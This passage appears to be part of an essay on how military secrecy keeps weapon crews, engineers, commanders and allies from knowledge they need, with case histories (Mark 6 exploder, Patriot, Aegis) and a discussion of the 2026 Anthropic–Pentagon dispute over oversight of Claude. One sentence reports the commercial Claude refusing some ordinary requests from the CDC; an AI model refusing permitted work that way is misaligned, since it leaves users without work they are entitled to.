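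American markings also restrict what allies can see. Information marked NOFORN may not go to foreign governments or citizens, while a REL TO marking lists the countries that may have it. An allied army can therefore own an American weapon without having access to all the American test results for it. Other countries have similar systems that differ in detail. Britain, for example, uses three levels called OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. The problems below should arise wherever a force divides its knowledge in this way, though the solutions will depend on local law.

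The American order has some safeguards against too much secrecy. Officials should not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need, and may not classify it to conceal inefficiency or prevent embarrassment. People who hold classified information can challenge its marking, but a crew that has never seen a report has to rely on someone with access to challenge the marking for them.

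### When crews do not learn what testers know

The US Navy's Mark 6 exploder shows what a force can lose by hiding a weapon from its users. It set off a torpedo when it detected a ship's magnetic field, so that the torpedo could explode under the hull, where ships had no armour. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter in the official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, the bureau began the project in 1922. On 8 May 1926 it sank an old submarine with the first shot, but it made no other destructive test before the war.

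The bureau feared that enemies would develop countermeasures or redesign their ships, so it did not tell the fleet that the exploder existed. Ships received torpedoes with a dummy called the Mark 5, which was identical except for the secret feature. A small group at the Navy's torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island, assembled and tested the real device in seclusion. Even the people who worked on it had only a vague idea of what it was.

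In 1939 Newport reported that some exploders were going off too early and that it did not know why. A physicist and his assistants worked on the problem for about a week, found four causes, and told the bureau that the engineers were not using proper tests. The bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate. Since these outsiders quickly found what the small group had missed, a larger circle would probably have found more.

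Ordinary training could also have exposed the faults. In exercises, crews set their torpedoes to run beneath the target to avoid damaging it, and the Mark 6 exploder was made for that kind of shot. If the torpedoes had carried the Mark 6, each exercise would have doubled as a test of it. The bureau's new head, Admiral Blandy, relaxed the secrecy in the summer of 1941 by training selected officers and issuing some of the exploders, but too late for the fleet to test them before the war.

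In combat, some torpedoes exploded early and others did not explode at all. Submariners believed that about 10 per cent exploded early, while the bureau put the figure at no more than 2 per cent. The Pacific Fleet's commander, Admiral Nimitz, eventually ordered his submarines and destroyers to disable the magnetic feature. The official history dates this order to July 1943, while NavWeaps, a naval reference site, dates it to June. NavWeaps reports that before then many captains left port with the feature switched on, as ordered, and switched it off once they were out of sight of land. Their orders were therefore not a reliable guide to how much crews relied on the exploder.

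The Navy gained little from the secrecy. Britain, Germany and Italy all had magnetic exploders before the war. Japan thought them unworkable, though it may have known enough about the Mark 6 to reduce the magnetism of its ships. The bureau later improved the exploder, but the fleet no longer wanted it.

Secrecy was only one cause of the failure; the official history also cites unrealistic tests and the exploder's extreme complexity. Openness would not have been enough by itself, because crews' reports help only if somebody believes them. Crews did have a chance to see another serious fault in the Navy's torpedoes. In 1938, half the torpedoes that a destroyer command fired in practice off California malfunctioned. Many came up with mud on their noses from the seabed 90 feet down, which showed that they were running too deep, but the bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance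 and rough handling.

*A New Perspective*, an article in *The Submarine Review*, argues that new information means the story that blames the bureau needs substantial rewriting. The official history's verdict on secrecy still deserves some weight, because the Navy had little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes.

The evidence is weaker for the French mitrailleuse of 1870, a secret weapon whose crews and commanders knew too little to use it well. It looked like a bronze cannon but contained 25 rifle barrels, which a soldier fired by turning a handle. Weapons and Warfare reports that its crews trained in great secrecy before the war with Prussia. According to Forgotten Weapons' *Reffye Mitrailleuse Video*, they did not see the manual until they received the guns for combat, and their commanders knew no more than they did. They used the weapon like artillery, at long range, where it was ineffective.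 The French had also boasted of a secret weapon, so the Prussians tended to aim their heaviest guns at it.

The two accounts differ on how much the crews had learned beforehand, and the second wrongly describes Reffye, the French officer who developed the gun, as Belgian. Even without secrecy, officers might have mistaken the gun for artillery because it was mounted on a cannon's carriage. If secrecy did contribute, the missing fact was the gun's effective range, which the French could have told the crews without revealing how the gun was built.

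### Giving a crew the limit without the cause

One remedy is to state a system's limits at a lower classification level than the test report behind them. The Navy's torpedoes show that crews can use such a statement without knowing the cause of the problem. In January 1942 the Bureau of Ordnance told the fleet that an older torpedo, the Mark 10, ran 4 feet deeper than its setting. On 1 August it announced that the newer Mark 14 ran 10 feet too deep, so a captain who wanted a depth of 15 feet could set 5. The bureau did not yet know why the Mark 14 ran deep, but the captains still got good results.

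The captains could not have foreseen that correcting the depth would expose a fault in the exploders. At the proper depth, torpedoes entered a ship's magnetic field some distance from the hull, and exploders that were out of adjustment went off early. When crews do not know the cause of a problem, the people who do have to test the workaround for side effects.

The air-base gun can illustrate how to write a statement of limits. Suppose that testers discover the following, and that all of it belongs to a compartment:

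- An enemy jammer makes the gun's radar merge the tracks of two aircraft that are close together.
- For 12 seconds after the tracks separate, the gun may confuse the two aircraft and fire at the wrong one.
- The United States knows how the jammer works because a spy supplied its design.

Suppose also that the soldiers operating the gun have no clearance at all. The testers could send them a warning that "performance may be degraded in complex electromagnetic environments". That reveals no secrets, but it does not tell the crew what to do. They could instead write "use approval mode when the enemy switches on the new jammer". The crew would know what to do but not when, since they cannot identify the jammer. If the warning leaked, the enemy would also learn that the jammer works and might start looking for the spy.

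A better approach is to look for a sign that the crew can see and that also has innocent causes. Tracks merge on the display whenever two aircraft fly in close formation, so a rule about merged tracks does not point to a jammer. The action has to be one that the crew can take with the equipment they have. The time limit should be longer than the real one, both for safety and because an enemy could recognise the figure of 12 seconds from its own trials. The notice might read:

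> This operating limit applies to software version 4.2. If two tracks merge on the display, switch to approval mode at once. Do not fire at the merged track, or at either track for 60 seconds after they separate, unless the camera or the drone squadron has identified it. If missiles are approaching the base, the site commander decides whether this limit applies. Report every merged track to the test office by the end of the shift. This limit remains in force until the test office withdraws it.

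The notice covers the mode, the action, the software version and who can make an exception. It omits the jammer, the reason for the confusion and the source of the knowledge. The reports will be useful to the testers, who, unlike the crew, can tell which merged tracks the jammer probably caused.

The testers also have to estimate what the limit costs. If tracks merge 30 times a month and each case keeps the gun in approval mode for 90 seconds, the total is

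30 × 90 = 2,700 seconds, or 45 minutes a month.

That seems a small drawback in quiet conditions, but it could be a large one during a raid, which is why the notice has an exception for missiles. The site commander who decides on the exception knows no more about the jammer than the crew does, so the testers should tell the commander separately how likely the gun is to fire at the wrong aircraft.

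Even this version could help an enemy, who would learn from it that two drones flying close together make the gun pause for a minute. The notice protects the spy and the jammer's design, but it reveals a weakness that the testers created by writing the rule. They should restrict its circulation even if it is unclassified, and withdraw it as soon as engineers have corrected the software.

Two checks before release would catch most mistakes. First, people without access to the compartment can try to guess the cause from the notice. If they name the jammer, the notice reveals too much. Second, a crew can try to follow the notice in a simulator. If the crew hesitates over which track it may fire at, the notice needs more detail.

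### Engineers who cannot see their product fail

Knowledge also has to get back to the people who build the weapon. An engineer without a clearance may learn that the gun malfunctioned but not where, against what target or under what jamming. The obvious remedy, clearing the engineer and the company, takes time. Vetting the AI company Anthropic for a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects, took 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In that time, the soldiers and companies that adapted Maven in 90-day cycles could have completed about six.

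Clearing one engineer may not be enough either, because that engineer may see the failure at a secure site and then be unable to describe it to the uncleared colleagues who write the software. The more the company divides its work among specialists, the more of them will need clearances.

An easier remedy is to remove anything classified from the weapon's logs before they go to the company, but this can also remove information the engineers need. At Dhahran in 1991, the crucial fact was how long the Patriot battery's computer had been running. If someone had removed all times from the log to conceal when the battery was on duty, the engineers could not have seen that the error grew the longer the computer ran. They would have needed only the hours since the last restart, which reveal much less. The company's engineers should therefore help decide which measurements the logs must keep, ideally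 before the first failure, when nobody yet knows which facts will be embarrassing.

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how little even a cleared supplier may see of how its product is used. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of large language models, AI systems that produce text and can carry out tasks with software tools. Claude is not a weapon, but the Pentagon has used a special version of it for national security work since March 2025. According to the district court's list of undisputed facts, Anthropic cannot read military users' instructions to the model or directly see how they use it. The special version records a risk score for each instruction, but the company cannot see the scores. Once the model is in place, the company cannot alter it or shut it down.

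Anthropic therefore depended on its customers to tell it what went wrong. It told the court that, apart from the negotiations over restrictions, government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. This is less reassuring because the company had no other way to learn of failures. Feedback did help in a case outside the military. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency. When Anthropic heard about this, it worked with the agency and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work.

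The dispute was about two restrictions in Anthropic's terms, which barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He added that the Pentagon had not accepted the company's offer to work together on the systems' reliability.

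In an earlier email quoted by the court, Amodei had based the restrictions on the company's knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The Pentagon knew what it wanted the models to do. Someone would have needed to know both to judge whether a particular use was safe. But sharing this knowledge would not have settled the whole disagreement, because the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also objected to any supplier having a veto. One side would still have had to give way on that.

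Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so its restrictions depended on the contract alone. It could not enforce them technically or detect a breach independently. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time when they wanted an exception. Someone at the company would then have had to judge a classified operation within minutes, using only the details the caller was allowed to share.

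In March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which excluded its products from Pentagon systems. Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the district court found one designation unlawful, partly because the company had no access to models already in use. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic still shapes Claude by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). One of the three judges dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.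 Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The courts' findings about the technology are compatible, because a supplier may have no control over the version in use but a great deal of control over the next one. The district court noted that the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new Claude model without Anthropic's supervision before approving it. Those tests are a good time to share knowledge. The testers could send the company a sanitised list of failures, and the company could reply with a list of its changes. The same arrangement would suit an autonomous weapon whose makers replace its software every few months.

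### Neighbouring units and allies

A drone squadron that flies past the air-base gun needs to know how to avoid looking like a target, but it does not need the gun's test reports. In 2003, American pilots did not even know where the Patriot batteries were. The remedy is a summary of the weapon's behaviour that its owners can release to everyone nearby, including allies.

The wording makes a great difference to what an enemy could learn from it. "The gun fires at fast, low aircraft that approach the base without a friendly signal" is accurate, but it also tells an attacker to come in slowly or from above. The gun's owners can instead describe what friendly aircraft should do:

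- Return through today's corridor, above today's minimum height.
- Check the identification transmitter before entering the area.
- If the transmitter has failed, stay outside the area and call the gun crew.
- Do not come closer until the crew confirms that the gun is in approval mode.

An enemy who obtained these instructions could send its own drones down the corridor. The owners can reduce that danger by changing the corridor and height every day, but a squadron that misses the day's message will fly down the previous day's corridor. A summary for a weapon whose route or timing changes in secret also needs a telephone number that somebody answers at any hour.

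The summary's second weakness is that it describes normal behaviour, while most accidents happen when something is abnormal. The four instructions would have dealt with the broken transmitters in the original example only because the gun's owners knew that transmitters break. Each neighbouring unit should therefore see a draft and say what its aircraft do that the instructions do not mention, such as returning with one engine or towing a target.

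Allied units are harder to include because foreign release often needs a separate decision. Josh Wallin, who studies AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that information classified too highly can fail to reach the organisations that need it, including in coalitions, where sharing is critical to coordination. A force that writes its summary for allies from the start needs to seek approval only once. If it adds allies later, it may have to rewrite a document its own units have already learned, and for a while those units and the allies will be following different versions.

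### Commanders who get a conclusion without the reasons

A test office may advise a commander "do not use automatic mode tonight" without being able to explain why, which leaves the commander unable to tell how firm the advice is. If 40 drones then approach the base, the commander can see the danger they pose but knows of the danger from automatic mode only through the written advice. The commander might sensibly ignore the advice, or follow it and lose the base. At the congressional hearing that Oliverio covered, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, described a similar difficulty, in which the person who makes the final decision may lack the information to challenge an AI system's recommendation.

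Admitting the commander to the compartment solves this problem for the commander but can recreate it for the crew. The commander will know why automatic mode is dangerous but will be unable to tell them. Commanders also change posts and may use dozens of systems, so the number of people admitted would grow quickly if every system had its own compartment.

The alternative is a cleared adviser, who knows the reasons and helps the commander without revealing them. The adviser must be able to say more than yes or no, because the commander needs to know how likely the failure is, what it would do, what would change the advice and whether anyone disagreed with it. An adviser can usually answer most of these questions without mentioning the cause. For example, the adviser could say that about one shot in ten would go at the wrong aircraft and that the risk ends when the fog lifts, which the commander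 can then weigh against the 40 drones.

This arrangement makes the commander depend on one adviser, whose mistakes the commander cannot detect. The force can lower this risk by having a second cleared person from outside the programme review the adviser's standing advice before an operation. It should also record the advice and the decision so that people with access can later check whether the two matched.

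A commander who gains access to the compartment may still not learn why a weapon that uses machine learning behaves as it does. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, calls the combination of opaque AI and secret national security work a "double black box", as Patel (2025) explains in a review of her book. In the example of the gun, the compartment is the outer box. Inside it, the commander might find a table of failures against the jammer, but no explanation of why the software confuses two aircraft or whether it would also confuse three.

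Deeks is mainly concerned with whether democratic institutions can hold a government to account. In a talk reported by Carnegie Mellon University, she argued that unlawful activity is already hard to identify in classified settings, and that it will become harder when people must also work out whether an AI tool complies with the law. Legal advisers who review autonomous weapons face both problems. They need access to the compartment, and they also need test results that show how the weapon behaves, because they may not be able to tell from its software.

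The argument applies to safety as well as law. Miller Center's *Losing public law values* points out that secrecy can make a policy worse by reducing the number of people who help develop it. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* warns that secrecy can encourage sloppiness and groupthink. Both points fit the history of the Mark 6, whose small team at Newport used poor tests for years with no outsider to object. They do not prove that secret programmes are generally worse, because failures and successes that stay secret cannot be counted. But the Newport case supports a rule that any compartment containing an autonomous weapon should include at least one experienced tester who did not work on the weapon.

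### Questions that people are not allowed to answer

Suppose a sergeant asks a tester whether the gun has problems at the new base, and the tester replies, "I can't discuss that." The sergeant may conclude that the tester is hiding a fault, does not know the answer or does not trust the crew. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, a refusal can damage the sergeant's belief in the tester's ability, benevolence or integrity, even if the tester has all three and is obeying the law. There seems to be no public measurement of how often this happens in weapon crews or how long the damage lasts.

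A refusal can also reveal the secret. Suppose that the gun has a classified fault at 20 per cent of bases. The tester always refuses to answer at those bases, but at the others refuses only a quarter of the time and otherwise says that there is no problem. After a refusal, the chance of a fault is

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25) = 50 per cent.

The crew now have good reason to worry but still do not know what to do. If the tester refused every time, a refusal would reveal nothing and the chance would stay at 20 per cent. That would protect the secret from spies, but the tester would also be useless to honest crews.

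Testers cannot say whether there is a fault, but they can always go through the operating limits that apply at the base. If every base has some limits, having a list does not reveal which bases have a secret fault. The sergeant gets a useful answer, and the tester does not have to lie. Lying would be the worst choice, because a crew that caught a tester giving false reassurance would have no reason to believe that tester later, even when the reassurance was true.

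If a tester explains on the first day which subjects are closed, and that they will refuse to discuss them whether or not there is a problem, the crew have less reason to take a later refusal personally. Someone the crew already trust, such as a senior sergeant from the same regiment, can also be admitted to the compartment to check that the limits make sense. The sergeant cannot share the reason for the limits either, but can tell the crew that they have seen it and would follow them.

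A contractor's questions can also damage the military's trust in it. Michael called Anthropic a risk partly because one of its executives had questioned a military software vendor about the use of Anthropic's technology during an operation. He thought this cast doubt on whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. The district court found that the record does not show whether the executive was concerned about Claude's ability to do the work, the morality or legality of the work, or something else. The record also does not identify any attempt to stop the use. Neither side disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

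Any careful engineer would want to ask the question if it was about performance, but if it was about morality, the Pentagon had more reason to wonder what the company might do next. The public cannot tell which it was, and perhaps the officials who heard about it second-hand could not either. A supplier and its customer can avoid some of this suspicion by agreeing in advance who may ask about classified uses and whom they should ask, and that questions about faults are part of the job. Without such an agreement, engineers may learn that it is safest not to ask, and the armed forces will then lose the help of the people most likely to recognise a failure from its description.

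### Using AI to decide what is secret

Many of these remedies depend on an official having time to decide who can see which sentences. The Pentagon has hundreds of officials who can classify information, and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. In an August 2026 notice, the Air Force complained that old-fashioned software leaves these officials with outdated documents, high error rates and frequent over-classification.

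On 5 October 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a trial of AI for this work. According to Lawrence, the Pentagon is to begin a small deployment within six months of the order. It will use an Air Force system, the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). If the trial succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. According to the memo, the present procedures lead to incorrect classifications and trap vital data in separate parts of the organisation. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models it would use.

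Weapon crews would benefit most from consistency. A system that compared a test report with every relevant classification guide might show that a limit on running time is only Confidential, although the report that contains it is Top Secret. It might also find paragraphs that could be shared with an ally. Wallin thinks automation could reduce misclassification, and that the vast majority of information is probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to be a serious worry.

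The errors that do matter could spread faster. If a system processed the whole paper backlog and wrongly released one page in 10,000, the result would be

140,000,000 / 10,000 = 14,000 pages.

Hundreds of human officials may well make more mistakes than a single system, but their mistakes vary, while the system may get the same kind of fact wrong in every programme. Wallin also warned that information would reach allies faster, and that an enemy might steal it from an ally with weaker computer security.

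Some barriers would remain even if a report were marked correctly. Lowering it from Top Secret to Secret does not admit anyone to a compartment or give an uncleared engineer a clearance. Someone who understands both the jammer and the gun crew's display also still has to turn the test report into instructions, such as the rule about merged tracks.

Wallin's other concern was aggregation, in which an enemy works out a secret from several documents that are harmless separately. For example, one notice tells crews to be careful with merged tracks, another tells crews at three coastal bases to restart the radar after heavy rain, and a third changes the minimum height for friendly drones. Anyone who collected enough of these notices would have a fair description of the gun's weaknesses. The test office should therefore read each new notice together with all the earlier ones before releasing it,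 and withdraw any earlier notices that crews no longer need.

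## Training crews, neighbouring units and commanders

Suppose the testers have told the gun crew to switch to approval mode whenever two tracks merge. The crew still have to notice the merged tracks during a raid and remember to switch. That takes practice, and they get little of it because the machine handles the ordinary cases by itself.

### Why automation demands more expertise

Hawley calls it a myth that operators need less expertise as machines do more. Operators still have to judge the cases that the software handles badly. These are rare, so operators seldom practise on them and find it hard to stay alert while waiting for one. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

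People who monitor a reliable machine also tend to rely on it too much, even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when the sergeant overlooks a missile that the gun has not marked. In an error of commission, the person follows the machine's bad advice, for example by approving a shot at a friendly drone.

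Telling crews to be more suspicious does not solve the problem. Suppose the gun classifies 995 of every 1,000 tracks correctly. A crew that accepts every classification makes five mistakes. A suspicious crew catches four of the gun's five errors but also overrules it on 2 per cent of the tracks it had right, which leaves

1 + (995 × 0.02) ≈ 21 mistakes.

The suspicious crew would do better than the crew that accepts everything only if it wrongly overruled the gun on fewer than four tracks in 995, or about 0.4 per cent. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a force that would rather miss a drone than kill a pilot can tolerate more needless overrides. It still needs people who can tell a real error from a track that only looks odd. An ordinary exercise may not reveal who they are, because a crew that never questions the gun scores 99.5 per cent.

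Crews also lose skills when a machine does most of the work. In 2009, ice caused the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 to switch off. The pilots then stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall, despite the warnings. Kahn and colleagues report concerns that automation had eroded pilots' skills, although the cockpit also gave the crew many confusing alerts. Airline pilots are highly trained, so weapon crews with shorter courses have more reason to worry about losing their skills.

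### Patriot training before and after 2003

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. According to Hawley, engineers had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, a system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, where there were many more aircraft and more chances to misidentify them. But the Army came out of the 1991 Gulf War very confident in Patriot and began to rely on automatic mode. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper but did not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

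The Army then gave operators less training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. Courses focused on certifying soldiers for the duty roster, mostly through rote drills. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) observed in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that a soldier could pass every separate task and still be "clueless" about how to fight an air battle. Crews also learned to trust the system without question. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the mistaken engagement.

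The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained "to such a limited standard". A technical specialist on the investigation later read Hawley's 1992 paper and told him it had predicted everything that happened.

The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong and increased oversight of firing decisions. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught soldiers to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 the courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. The same kinds of incident still occurred when tests departed from the script.

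The shortage of time is easy to underestimate. Hawley and colleagues cite one estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice to become an entry-level expert, and another of 10,000. A soldier who practises for ten hours a week, 48 weeks a year, during a three-year posting gets

10 × 48 × 3 = 1,440 hours,

or 29 per cent of the lower estimate. The estimates come from general research on expertise, and not everyone in a crew has to be an expert. The quality of practice matters too. Soldiers improve when a coach watches them and explains why each decision was good or bad, but much of the training that the researchers saw in units was closer to free play.

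Later evidence suggests the problem persisted. In fiscal year 2010, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training. Patriot hit all five of its targets in the 2017 tests, but DOT&E wrote that training "remained inadequate" for complex engagements, as it had been in three earlier rounds of tests. DOT&E's report for 2018 again listed training among the system's long-standing shortfalls.

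In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers and asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. On a scale where 8 was the worst, an incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9 and automation bias averaged 3.0. Most soldiers thought the Army had already drilled the danger of automation bias into them, but warrant officers, who are the technical specialists, worried about it more than the others did.

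Training may have made most crews properly cautious, or people who know less about the system may not notice how much they depend on it. The groups were too small to tell which is true, but the soldiers' main complaint supports the second explanation. They had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, often on deployment, and some knew which settings to change without knowing what the changes did.

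Units also have trouble finding time and equipment for training. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2018) reports that of seven Patriot battalions that sent equipment for repair after deployment between 2014 and 2017, only one got it back within the required 180 days. The Army has since called Patriot its "most stressed force element" and plans to add four battalions, according to Trevithick's *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter* (2025). The new battalions should eventually ease the strain, but they will first need experienced people from the existing ones.

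Better recruits or simpler equipment might reduce the need for training. Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System*, found that scoring one category higher on the Army's aptitude test helped operators at least as much as a year's experience. Their measures included aircraft destroyed and missiles saved, but these don't show how well operators avoid friendly fire. In the U.S. Army's *Air Defenders test newest Patriot Missile upgrades*, a sergeant says the new version is much easier to learn because soldiers need only key words instead of a memorised database. That should free time for harder lessons, such as when to use each command, which soldiers still have to know.

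### What the Navy's Aegis crews learn

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's shipboard air defence system, because the two have similar automatic functions but the services use them differently.

| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Official preference | Guidance from 2002 makes automatic engagement the default | Training and doctrine favour decisions by sailors |
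| Automatic functions | A few broad modes | Separate rules for identifying tracks, removing false ones, recommending targets and firing |
| Identifying a track | Crews leaned heavily on the system's classification | Several qualified officers and sailors take part, even when the system is in an autonomous mode |
| Teaching about error | Before 2003, trust the system | Expect identification equipment to fail |
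| Standard of training | Rote drills before joining the duty roster | A "never-ending process" |

Aegis crews can switch on the system's identification rules separately or together, so a ship can automate one task without automating the others. Patriot's automatic mode is closer to all or nothing. The study does not establish which officer on a ship or in a battery chooses the settings, though that person probably needs the most training. It also gives little detail on how either service certifies its crews.

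Two organisations can use similar machines in very different ways, but the comparison does not show that the Navy's way prevents more accidents. Patriot often faces ballistic missiles, which leave a person little time to decide, and the Army's 2002 guidance gives this reason for using automatic mode. A ship's crew has its captain aboard, while a Patriot battery takes orders from a headquarters elsewhere. A fair test would need to compare how often each system fired and how crowded the sky was.

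Aegis has had serious accidents too. According to Kahn and colleagues, in the *Vincennes* shootdown of 1988 Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew took it for a military aircraft. The Navy then spent more than ten years studying how crews make decisions. It concluded that training must develop judgement in ambiguous situations and treat the team as more than a collection of individuals.

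Part of the study's evidence about what the Navy teaches is a training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it doesn't show what the *Vincennes* crew had learned. The manual warns that identification equipment may malfunction, but it also says that if time is short and the right reply does not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". That rule would have been dangerous for the British Tornado of 2003, whose transponder had failed. Teaching people that a machine can mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy is of limited use if the fallback procedure leads them to make the same mistake.

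A good training culture also has to be maintained. In 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment before the incident. Comparing countries that train Patriot crews differently would be more informative than comparing Patriot with Aegis, because the weapon system would be the same, but no such study appears to be public.

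### Reading about a machine or practising with it

Crews can learn about a machine from documents or by using it. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in a reconnaissance game. A model card is a short document that describes how an AI model works and where it performs well or badly.

The 60 participants came from a university and nearly all had played video games regularly. Each flew one simulated aircraft while a rule-based AI flew another. Together they had four minutes to find out which targets were hostile and what weapons the hostile ones carried. An aircraft had to fly within a weapon's range to identify it. The AI's aircraft could survive more damage, so it made sense to give it the dangerous work. Players could let the AI set its own priorities, set them for it or steer it directly.

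The researchers divided the players into three groups of 20. One group read a six-page document about the AI, another had a practice round with it, and the third learned only the basic commands. Everyone then played four rounds. The researchers recorded scores and tactics, and paused the game to check what players knew about the situation. At the end, they asked players about workload, trust and what the AI would do in three situations.

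| Preparation | Average score | Standard deviation | Correct answers about the AI, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic commands only | 1,275 | 236 | 1.50 |
| Document | 1,287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practice round | 1,295 | 253 | 1.84 |

Neither the scores nor the quiz answers differed significantly between the groups. The quiz came after four rounds, when everyone had experience of the AI, so it may not have detected an early difference. It was also very short. On one question with only two possible answers, 60 per cent of the people who had read the document answered correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

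The groups used different tactics, especially in the first two rounds. Both prepared groups gave the AI more of the dangerous work. The readers adopted this tactic fastest but tended to stick to it. Many left all the weapons to the AI and scored about 1,300 points: 600 for identifying the targets and 700 for keeping their own aircraft undamaged. To score higher, they had to finish early, which meant taking some of the risk themselves.

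Readers also used the AI's automatic mode less than the other players did. Some players avoided it because they did not understand it and would not experiment once the score counted. Players who had practised with the AI were more willing to use automatic mode, but they reported more effort and frustration, and said they understood less well why the AI acted as it did. Eight readers said they needed one or two rounds before they could apply what they had read. Bowers and colleagues therefore recommend combining documents, structured practice and free experimentation.

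That last item can be reconciled with Hawley and colleagues' criticism of free play. Experimenting helps a beginner discover what a machine does, while coaching helps someone who already knows the machine make better decisions with it. A new crew could spend a morning trying to confuse the air-base gun before the coached lessons begin.

The experiment is only suggestive for weapons, since the AI followed simple rules and nobody's life was at risk. But it gives trainers reason to worry that crews who have only read about a gun's failures will avoid automatic mode when they need it. Seven players steered the AI so closely that they neglected their own aircraft and often became overwhelmed. Hawley warns that crews who supervise too closely could likewise fail to cope with a large missile attack.

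### A training sequence

The evidence supports parts of the following five-step sequence, but nobody appears to have tested the whole of it.

Trainers should teach the gun's limits and failures before console procedures. Trainees who do not receive a good mental model will make up their own, and a wrong one is hard to replace. The instructor could show the gun firing at a simulated friendly drone with a broken transmitter, then ask the crew to explain why. The lesson takes only a day, but testers have to prepare it and someone has to clear the material for release. The lesson often fails because it turns into a list to memorise. It can also frighten crews away from automatic mode, so it should include a raid that only automatic mode can stop.

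**2. Hard cases in simulation.** Next, the crew work through ambiguous tracks with a coach, who asks what they decided and why. The U.S. Army Research Institute developed similar computer lessons for new Patriot crews, based on how experts approach ill-defined problems. Its validation study suggested that the lessons would be a useful supplement to existing courses. The main requirement is time from good coaches. A coach who spends two hours a week with each of 12 crews needs 24 hours a week.

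Simulation is limited because it contains only what its makers thought of. Designers can also misjudge how people will respond. Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 Max assumed that pilots would respond in certain ways if its new flight-control software misbehaved. On three flights the pilots responded differently, and two of the aircraft crashed. The gun's designers should therefore watch some of the simulator sessions and check whether crews act as the designers expected.

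**3. Faults without warning.** After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, asked for Patriot training with "unbriefed surprises". An instructor might freeze one track or make the gun label a friendly drone as hostile. Most runs should have no fault, or the crew will learn to overrule a gun that is usually right. But chance alone is a poor way to schedule the faults. If each run has a one-in-ten chance of a fault, the proportion of crews that complete 20 runs without seeing one is

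0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 per cent.

The instructor should make sure each crew faces a few faults and keep the timing secret. Some should come late in a long shift, because Patriot crews on deployment work 12 to 24 hours at a time and a one-hour session cannot teach them to stay alert for that long. This takes a lot of time, since a whole shift may produce only one useful minute. Instructors usually go wrong by repeating the same few faults until they become another drill. Hawley and colleagues point out that the surprises of 2003 were examples of a larger class, and that the next war will bring others.

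**4. Exercises with neighbouring units.** The drone squadron should fly past the gun while it is unloaded and in automatic mode, with at least one drone's identification transmitter switched off. The pilots can then see on the gun's display when their own aircraft start to look hostile. This needs flying hours, closed airspace and two units that are free on the same day. In fiscal year 2004 DOT&E called for Patriot tests in exercises with allies and many types of aircraft, and it was still calling for them in 2017. Planners also tend to remove irregularities for safety, so that every transmitter works and every pilot keeps to the corridor. If a full exercise is impossible, pilots can spend an hour at the console watching recordings of their own flights.

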